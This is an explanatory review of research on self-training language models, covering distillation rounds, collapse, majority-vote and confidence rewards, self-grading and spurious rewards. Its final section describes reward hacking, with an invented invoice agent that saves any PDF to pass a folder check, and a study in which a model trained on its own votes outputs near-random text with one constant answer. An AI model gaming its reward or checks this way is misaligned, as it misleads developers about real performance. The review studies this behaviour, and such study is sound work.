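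The full table also shows how the trained model did when it had its notes in view. These are the WebWalkerQA scores for the runs with self-written notes:

| Teacher's notes | How the trained model worked | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | Without notes | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| One fixed set | With its notes | 19.9 | 9.0 | Not reported |
| Chosen for each step | Without notes | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
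| Chosen for each step | With its notes | 32.1 | 31.3 | Not reported |

With the fixed set, the model got worse at using notes before it got worse at working alone. After round 2 it scored 18.7% alone but only 9.0% with its notes. The model with its notes was the teacher for round 3, and its student scored 8.5%.

The same thing happened when DeepSeek-V4, a stronger model, wrote the notes. After two rounds of off-policy training with a fixed set, the agent scored 31.0% without notes, its best result so far, but only 14.1% with them. One round later, its score without notes fell to 12.8%. An operator who tested the agent only without notes would have missed the low score with notes that gave one round's warning of this collapse.

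### Correcting bad attempts or showing good ones

The third comparison was between training on the student's attempts (on-policy) and training on the teacher's (off-policy). Ye and colleagues had found on-policy training better in a single round of distillation. On WebWalkerQA, it was also better in the first round, but not in the third. All these runs used DeepSeek-V4's notes, chosen for each step.

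| Model and training | WebWalkerQA: untrained | WebWalkerQA: rounds 1, 2, 3 | GAIA: untrained | GAIA: rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, on-policy | 16.6 | 35.0, 32.4, 31.5 | 13.6 | 28.8, 27.2, 25.6 |
| 4B, off-policy | 16.6 | 30.6, 30.7, 33.1 | 13.6 | 29.8, 30.1, 33.3 |
| 8B, on-policy | 21.8 | 33.9, 31.5, 32.2 | 18.5 | 28.5, 27.8, 23.9 |
| 8B, off-policy | 21.8 | 32.9, 31.8, 34.6 | 18.5 | 30.1, 28.8, 29.8 |

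Chen and colleagues argue that an on-policy teacher can only make local corrections to an attempt that may already have gone wrong. If the student is far from any useful page, the teacher may have no good next step to recommend. The student's attempts also grew from an average of 2.5 turns before training to 21.9 after a single on-policy update, while the teacher's averaged 4.5. Longer attempts take more compute, so runs with the same number of questions can use different amounts of it.

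The comparison is flawed because the off-policy runs also discarded the teacher's failed attempts, which may explain some of their stability. "Collapse" is too strong a word for the on-policy runs in the table, which lost a few points but stayed well above the untrained models.

Off-policy training didn't improve the results from a fixed set of notes, either. With DeepSeek-V4's notes, it ended at 12.8%, below the 19.9% for on-policy training. How the teacher got its notes seems to matter more than which model made the attempts.

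### What the stable recipe shows

The recommended recipe combines general notes, chosen for each step, with off-policy training on successful attempts. It raised the smaller model's WebWalkerQA score from 16.6% to 33.1%, but 14.0 of those 16.5 points came in the first round. The larger model gained 12.8 points, 11.1 of them in the first round. With self-written notes, the smaller model gained 13.4 points, all but one of them in the first round. These gains lasted and may have accumulated a little, but nothing suggests that they compounded. The full table has no margins of error, so the small later gains are uncertain.

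The agents also had outside help. The recipe trains only on attempts that passed a task-level check, and DeepSeek-V4 wrote the notes in six of the eight three-round runs in the full table. In the other two, the smaller model wrote its own notes, and it held its gains in one run but collapsed in the other.

It isn't entirely clear which model made the teacher's attempts. According to the main text, it was the student model with the notes in view. According to an appendix, it was DeepSeek-V4, and the self-written runs differed only in who wrote and selected the notes. The scores fit the main text better. Each new student tended to score close to what the previous model had scored with its notes, even when that was 9%, and a strong outside teacher is unlikely to have scored that low. If the appendix is right, though, even the models in the run with self-written notes learned from a stronger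 model's behavior.

### A year on the job

Three rounds is a short test for a system meant to keep learning. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small models for up to a year of simulated days and fine-tuned them every night. In most of the 127 runs, Qwen3-0.6B worked through 30 requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online store, and a simulated shopper reacted to each attempt. A judge chose the attempts used each night to train a set of LoRA weights.

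The model trained on its attempts rather than its notes, though notes played a small part. In most conditions, after the judge rejected an attempt, the model got one retry with the user's comment and its own written lesson as a hint. If the retry succeeded, the model trained on it with the hint removed, much as in context distillation.

A test on 50 held-out requests gave each model a score from 0 to 100, and the untrained model scored about 13. The result depended on the judge:

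- When the store's own score decided which attempts were good enough, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed there. In the one such run that lasted a year, it scored between 55 and 64 from day 14 on.
- When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14.
- When it judged its attempts after hearing the user's reaction, five year-long runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6. They were back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero.

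Kongsilp tried three other ways of adding the LoRA weights, including freezing the old ones, and none stopped the decline.

Training taught the model a simple skill, pressing "Buy Now," which a collapsed model had stopped doing. The untrained model bought something in only 19% of the tests and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on the store's score, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A subtler skill might be gained or lost differently.

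Training on a few failed attempts could ruin a run. Kongsilp also tried a separate, frozen model as the judge, which read only the request and the user's reaction. One version counted "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Three of the five runs with that version trained on one to three failed attempts on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Across the 20 runs with any version of this judge, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13 runs, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower had never trained on anything.

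Among the 97 two-week runs that trained at least once, those with a higher share of failures in their training data tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first-night comparison is better evidence, because those models all started from about the same level.

Keeping failures out of the training data wasn't enough to keep scores high. The final version of the judge accepted an attempt only after a clear verdict from the user. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although only 2 to 10% of their training examples were failures. They trained on about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't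 know why the scores fell and suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two attempts a day to see whether its scores fall too.

In a customer-service test, Qwen3-1.7B's overall score fell even when it trained only on examples confirmed correct by the true outcome, because those examples covered too little. The model handled airline and retail requests, and telecom questions appeared only in the exams. About three-quarters of its successes came from airline requests, so it practiced those most. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks it solved fell from 23% to 13%. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its telecom score fell from 32% to 10%.

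The runs differed in more than the judge. Those judged by the true outcome had no retries and skipped an extra training step that favored a successful retry over the failed attempt before it. The retries and the extra step could explain some of the decline under the other judges. All the users were simulated, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards. A larger model might judge itself better and go more rounds before declining.

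### Having the model rehearse what it knows

The telecom result is an example of forgetting, which also occurred in SEAL when the model was trained on one passage after another. A standard remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. But people who fine-tune a model often don't have its original training data. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) had the model write the examples of old tasks itself.

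Before an update, the researchers froze a copy of the model and gave it descriptions of four kinds of task, including math word problems and questions about everyday situations. The copy wrote practice questions and answers, and the model being updated trained on these along with the new material. The researchers used four other tests, which played no part in the replay, to check whether it also protected skills they hadn't described.

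When Qwen3-4B learned a new classification task without replay, its average score on those four tests fell by 4.3 points. Replaying one old task reduced the loss only slightly, to 4.0 points. When all four were replayed, the average rose by 0.9 points with real examples and 1.1 points with self-written ones. The model learned the new task equally well in every case.

A model can forget many answers while its average accuracy stays about the same. In one experiment, the model lost correct answers on 3.56% of the questions and gained them on 3.61%, so its accuracy barely changed. Cho and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct. After the models studied medical questions with self-written replay of all four tasks, the share was 96.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 88.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

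Changing the weights less at each step can also help. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B gained 12.0 points on the new classification task at the lowest learning rate and kept 97% of its correct answers on the four outside tests. At the highest rate, it got slightly worse at the new task and kept only 33% of those answers. A lower learning rate is worth trying first because it needs no extra data.

With a fixed budget of 256 training examples, using 59 of them for self-written replay reduced the worst loss on the outside tests from 1.56 points to 0.68. But it also reduced the gain in medical knowledge from 1.17 points to 0.49.

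Nearly all of this evidence comes from single updates. Cho and colleagues tried two updates in a row only once, with the smallest model and a single training run per method. The largest loss on an outside test was 12.7 points with self-written replay and 8.8 points with no replay. Adding the first new task to the replay list before the second update cut that loss to 3.7 points, but the largest loss on a replayed task grew from 5.5 points to 9.8. One run per method is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the protection to last through a long series of updates.

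Someone also has to list the skills worth keeping. In another single run, the model itself proposed additions to the list, and afterward it did worse on the new task and on all four outside tests. Its score on one math test fell from 78% to 20%, partly because the grader could no longer find a final number in many of its answers. That run was not compared with one that used a fixed list. Replay also trains the model on whatever the old model would have said, including its mistakes.

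### Model collapse and the reply to it

Training a model on text it wrote might seem to risk a different problem, which researchers call model collapse. The best-known study, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement collection of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more and more text that the first model would have been likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced.

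The argument for why this happens starts with rare things. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and each model learns only from 1,000 texts written by the one before. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a rare fact is missing from the text one model writes, the next model never sees it and can't pass it on. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a fact has a 99.9% chance of being lost eventually, even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. The chain of models finally settles on repeating one thing.

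The language-model experiment had a milder result than this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later interpreted its results as showing that the models' prediction error rose, then fell and leveled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, they saw only minor degradation. Their models also generated text by searching for high-probability continuations, which probably removed rare material faster than ordinary sampling would.

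The main reply came from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that earlier studies mostly threw away the old data in each round, whereas developers usually add to it. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. The error rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

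They also worked out the mathematics for linear models, which are much simpler than language models. If $E$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = E\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} \le E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E$$

If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of new error. If the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so it can shift the model by about a tenth as much, and it adds about a hundredth as much squared error. A larger data set alone doesn't have this effect. If the tenth model trains on ten times as much data, but the ninth model generated all of it, the squared errors add up as $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$, which grows slowly but without limit.

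Even in the reply's experiments, image models that kept all their data still got worse, though much more slowly, and they stopped producing minor details such as glasses. The children's stories used as "original" data had been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not by people.

Some of the argument since then has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One group called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser's group saw the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had leveled off. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses another standard, comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

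Researchers also disagree about how much original data is needed to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and other work in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model that keeps all its data can avoid collapse even as the real share shrinks toward zero. The same paper also constructs cases, without those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. These results rest on different assumptions, and nobody has shown which assumptions best describe a large language model.

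Keeping the original data is an easy precaution in any case, but it protects common material better than rare material. Schaeffer and colleagues think the danger of total collapse is overstated, but they still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat. *Position* (2026), another position paper, argues that text from marginalized communities is likely to disappear first, and that collecting more of it helps only communities that can afford to do it.

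When something checks an agent's attempts, each round of training brings in information from outside the model, unlike in these experiments. That would explain how Kongsilp's model could train on its own attempts for a year without collapsing, as long as they were selected using the store's score. But not every filter works. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) retrained four code-writing models on their own programs. Without a filter, all four scored close to zero on LiveCodeBench by the fifth round. On another coding test, MBPP+, every model's scores fell under every filter tested.

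The way a model's text is sampled and selected may do more damage than the fact that the model wrote it. If a model trains once on a fair sample of its own answers, the expected change to its weights is zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When a model trains on its own answers, each answer pulls the weights toward itself in proportion to how often the model already gives it, and the pulls cancel out. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model trained this way on its answers to 3,000 questions became no surer of its outputs over five rounds. Self-training generally changed the model's confidence far more than its knowledge. Adding reference data, the usual defense against collapse, overcorrected the confidence. In a single run, choosing training examples by the model's own confidence made its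 overconfidence worse.

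## Where does the training signal come from when nobody supplies the answers?

Kongsilp's model kept its gains for a year when it trained only on attempts that an online store had scored well. Most tasks have no such score. Human answers are expensive, and there are none for problems nobody has solved. Researchers have tried four substitutes: agreement among a model's own answers, its confidence, its grades for its own work, and problems it sets itself. The first three mostly make a model more reliable at tasks it can already do some of the time. Problems it sets itself can also extend what it can do, if running a program determines the correct answer.

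### Agreement among the model's own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) gets its training signal from a vote among the model's own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated its most common final answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of those attempts, with a reward of 1 for each one that matched the most common answer and 0 for the rest. The vote is repeated as training goes on, so the answer treated as correct can change.

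The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after training. AMC is a high-school math contest, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

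These are large gains for a method without an answer key, but each model was tested on the same questions it had trained on. Zuo and colleagues report that training on one test also raised scores on the others. People still supplied the questions, and the vote works only if a program can compare the final answers.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with math. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle level. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing at something other than math, such as finishing within the token limit or putting its answer in the place the grader checks. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and its score on those problems rose to 71.2%. The gain on the hardest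 problems was much smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

### What a vote can and can't correct

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. In five independent attempts, the right answer wins the vote if it comes up three, four or five times:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

So the vote is right about 68% of the time, which is better than a single attempt. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. More attempts make both results more extreme. With 65 attempts, the vote is right about 95% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

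Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. One is bad luck in the sample. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that $m$ attempts produce a different winner from the answer the model usually prefers is at most

$$e^{-2m\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

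which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. The other reason is that the model prefers the wrong answer, and no number of attempts can fix that. Nor can the model generally detect it, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

Training then strengthens whichever answer won. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens if each update goes as far as it can. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If $p$ is now the probability of the majority answer, the next value is

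$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7. Starting from the two cases above, and assuming enough attempts that the model's preferred answer wins every vote, the chance of a right answer changes like this:

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
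|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the right answer | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Model prefers the wrong answer | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% |

Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up giving the majority answer every time, provided that answer never changes and each update makes it more likely.

A model can do better than this on questions with many possible answers, because the right one doesn't need half the votes. If the right answer gets 30% and the wrong ones get 5% each, the right answer will usually win. This may be one reason TTRL helped less on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where the wrong votes are split among only a few options.

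Zuo and colleagues see another benefit in scattered mistakes, which is that most of them are marked wrong even when the vote picks the wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose the answer to a problem is 42, and ten attempts give 17 three times, 42 once and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 17. The six scattered answers still correctly get 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a lucky hit. But all three attempts that get a reward are wrong, and the one right attempt gets nothing. Training on such a question can only reinforce a mistake, so the 92% is less reassuring than it sounds.

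It is harder to explain why a model trained with TTRL did better than its own initial majority vote. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote score before training. The proof by He covers one question at a time and assumes that the majority answer never changes. A model that trains on many questions at once may learn something from one question, such as how to finish an answer properly, that changes its majority answer on another.

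Several later methods try to catch bad votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the majority behind it is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. This reduces the damage from weak majorities but can't help when a strong majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check the answers, which can overturn a popular mistake but means the training signal no longer comes only from the model.

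### Confidence, and what sharpening means

A vote is no use for essays or advice, where no two answers are the same. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents Intuitor, which rewards a model's confidence instead. At each step, a confident model gives most of the probability to a few tokens, while an uncertain one spreads it widely. Intuitor measures how far the model's probabilities are from $U$, a completely even spread, and averages the result over the whole attempt:

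$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

People only have to supply the questions. The model attempts each question several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts it is more confident in.

He and colleagues tested a similar reward, the average log probability of an attempt's tokens, on 25 math problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on each problem separately and tracked the answer it gave when it always chose the most likely next token. In 22 cases, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

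They also trained the model on problems where its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, and it then solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong. But the same two problems had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model already had a good chance of solving them. When majority votes determined the reward and there were about 17,000 training problems, the model at first improved as much as one trained on the true answers, but it later got worse as it learned to exploit the reward.

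*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of training "sharpening". It shifts a model toward the responses the model itself rates most highly. In the paper's simplest version, the rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can miss its most probable response. Suppose it starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A splits evenly into ten solutions, each with an overall probability of 6%. Method B always leads to the same solution, which has a probability of 40%. A model that picks the most likely step each time will choose A and end up with a 6% solution. Calculating the probability of any one response is easy, but finding the most probable response can require a huge search. Sharpening does this search during training so the model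 doesn't have to repeat it for every question.

The search works only if the model sometimes produces the response it is looking for. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the original model's most probable response to question $x$. If that response comes up once in 20 attempts, the model needs about 20 attempts to see it. If it comes up once in a million, sampling is hopeless. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, though reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this cost.

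The proofs are about the most probable response, which may not be correct. Huang and colleagues tested whether it tends to be correct, using seven models and six tasks. They drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one, which often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step. Sharpening should therefore help when a model's most probable responses tend to be right but it doesn't yet produce them reliably. Once the model produces its most probable response every time, more sharpening can't improve it.

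### The gap between judging and producing

A model can also grade its own work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model answered instructions, scored its own answers and trained on the scores. Kongsilp used a simplified version of this for the runs in which the model judged its own attempts. In those runs, the model improved for a week and then got worse.

Self-grading can help only if the model is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the difference as

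$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_f)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$, and the other term is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the model filters them using its own grades. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it approves 50 answers, 25 of them right. Accuracy is 30% before filtering and 50% after, so the gap is 20 points, and training on the approved answers should raise the model's accuracy by about that much. If only 15 of the approved answers were right, the gap would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from its own grades.

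Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from a range of open models and had each model grade its own. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, and on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

| Task and model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia, 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
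| Sudoku, 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model gains almost nothing by grading its own answers. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, and filtering its own solutions nearly tripled the larger model's accuracy. The smaller model gained nothing because it couldn't check the grids reliably, even though the rules are simple. The smallest models couldn't improve themselves on ordinary math problems either. The models also graded their own answers generously, and every model's most common score on a scale of 1 to 10 was 10.

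When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on grade-school math, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in a model with 72 billion weights as in one with seven billion. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. This is the pattern expected from sharpening, since the models gave common right answers more consistently but lost rare ones. The two smaller models gained more in the first round than the gap allowed, and Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to better formatting.

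A stronger grader makes the gap larger, but the model then learns from another model's judgment. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that a majority vote can also serve as the grader. In the two-answer example with five attempts, the gap is about 8 points on a question the model gets right 60% of the time and about −8 points on one it gets right 40% of the time. Voting helps overall if a test has enough questions like the first.

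### Problems that a model sets itself

Every method so far still needs questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes the questions too. It makes up a coding problem, and Python runs the code to find the right answer. The model then tries to solve the problem, and Python checks the result. Comparable models had trained on collections of 2,000 to 484,000 problems, while Absolute Zero used no such collection. But it started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already learned from a large amount of human writing and code.

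The model can invent a problem that it can't solve, because running a program is much easier than working out what it will do or writing one with a given result. The method works only where answers can be checked more easily than they can be found. He and colleagues tested a reward based on this difference. Performance kept improving, without the later decline they saw with rewards based on votes and confidence, but they call this evidence preliminary.

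R-Zero, another 2025 system, doesn't use Python. One model, the challenger, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers them and trains on its own majority vote. According to He and colleagues, the challenger gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and it is penalized for repeating itself. This steers it toward problems that are neither trivial nor impossible, but the majority vote is least reliable on those problems. If a problem has two possible answers and the solver gives each half the time, the vote picks between them at random. As the problems get harder, the solver may be training on less and less accurate answers.

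*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, a version that restores some outside information. The challenger receives a few human-written examples, and the solver trains on a mixture of human-written and generated problems of medium difficulty.

Models that read images can also make up their own training problems. In *MM-Zero* (2026), this approach raised Qwen3-VL-8B's visual math score from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds without outside data. The model's average accuracy was still rising after the fifth round. These gains lasted longer than those in Song's experiments, but five rounds are too few to show when they would stop.

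### Can a closed loop teach a model anything?

The case against closed loops is based on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a message can't increase the information it contains about its source. All of a model's information about the world is in its weights. Its answers, votes and grades all come from those weights, so training on them can't add facts that the weights didn't contain.

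Huang and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that a model can have knowledge that is hard to use. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The two factors follow from 8,051 and the rules of arithmetic, so finding them adds no information in the theorem's sense. But finding them takes work, so a model that has learned to do it quickly is more useful. On this view, self-training saves the results of long computation in a form the model can use right away.

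The experiments support both sides, but on different tasks. The trivia results fit the information argument, because filtering can't produce a fact the model never learned. In Sudoku, the rules were enough to recognize solutions the model rarely found, which fits the computation argument. Even there, a closed loop can only use what the model can find and recognize, and the gap soon closed when Song's team repeated the cycle.

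Zuo and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, writing that TTRL could make lifelong learning without limits possible. Zuo also worked with He on the 2026 study, which concluded that training signals based on votes and confidence can't scale this way and that checks from outside the model are more promising.

Running code falls between the two positions. A program's output follows from the program and the rules of Python, so a model with unlimited time could work it out. In practice the model often gets it wrong, and running the program gives the correct output. That correction comes from outside the weights, so Absolute Zero isn't a closed loop in the way R-Zero is. A compiler also doesn't become a worse check as the model gets better, as He and colleagues point out. But running code only shows what follows from a program. An agent that needs to know whether a supplier's website now requires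 a login can't find out that way, or by taking a vote, so it has to try the site.

An outside signal is also limited by what its source knows. In Kongsilp's customer-service simulation, a separate model read the customers' reactions correctly and chose attempts to train on. But in 80% of the attempts it chose, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked the agent anyway. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know the agent had failed.

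Existing text is another outside source of training signal. A developer can hide the next word of a document, have the model reason about it and reward a correct guess. Nobody has to label the text, but the document's writer still supplied the answer. He et al. also put SEAL in this group, although in Zweiger et al.'s experiments its rewards came from SQuAD's questions and reference answers.

### When random rewards raise scores too

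A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from its reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this by assigning rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the right answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

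*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the MATH-500 experiment and also tried rewarding wrong answers that had won a majority vote. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse.

A random reward says nothing about which answers are right, and on average its pushes on the weights should cancel out, as they do when a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations for the gains:

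- The training algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability. This limit, called clipping, may favor habits the model already has, and Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test that the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
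- What matters may be how strong the model is to begin with. Supporters of this explanation argue that the effect of clipping is too small to teach anything, and they found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that just leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially change a Qwen-Math model's starting score. If training then teaches the model to use the box, its score will rise even if its math doesn't improve.

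*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested a model on LiveMathBench, where it showed no evidence of having memorized the problems. Its score rose slightly after training, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The paper suggests that formatting caused this gain. Memorization probably explains more of the gain on MATH-500.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do. The researchers trained two versions of a model on the same attempts with the same random rewards. One changed more than the other, so the difference came from the starting models. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the results depended heavily on whether the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem. On this account, the prompt brings out a skill the model already has, and some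 of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

These controls make TTRL's largest gains, which were for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, less convincing. That model improved by 36.7 points on MATH-500, but random rewards gave it more than half that gain in a different setup. TTRL also raised Llama 3.1 8B by 15.1 points on MATH-500, where random rewards did little or nothing for it. The votes therefore probably carried useful information for Llama, even if they only helped it give answers it could already sometimes reach.

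## How can a model satisfy its training signal without getting better?

A training signal usually measures only part of what a developer wants. Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent with a script that checks whether a PDF has appeared in the right folder. Downloading last month's invoice passes the check, but so does saving any other PDF. If the agent ever tries this shortcut, training will reinforce it, because it works every time and the honest method doesn't. With invented numbers, a long training run might go like this:

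| Stage of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the check | Attempts that fetch the right invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| The agent learns to log in | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| The shortcut spreads | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| The shortcut takes over | 90% | 96% | 6% |

A model that reward hacks scores well on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. At first its score and its real performance rise together, because the model is learning something useful. Then the gap between them grows from one point to 90, but a developer who watches only the pass rate will see steady progress throughout.

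### When the model is also the judge

A scoring script stays the same during training, so the developer can find a loophole, fix it and train again. When a model judges its own work, every update to its weights also changes the judge. The model can then raise its score by doing better work or by judging more leniently. For example, if the reward comes from a majority vote among the model's own answers, a model that answers 7 to every question gets full marks.

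In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Sheikh Shafayat, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues ran this kind of training long enough to see it fail. As in TTRL, the reward came from a majority vote, here among 32 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at each math problem. For comparison, they rewarded other runs using the true answers. They tested both kinds of run on contest problems that weren't in the training data.

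Training on votes worked about as well as training on the true answers when the problems were 12,000 from MATH or 919 from past AIME exams. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast with votes as with true answers. The model trained on votes peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at roughly twice the original model's accuracy, and then collapsed, while the one trained on true answers kept improving slowly.

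The reward jumped at about the time accuracy collapsed. The researchers read the model's outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Under the voting scheme, these outputs earned an almost perfect reward. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the smaller one collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

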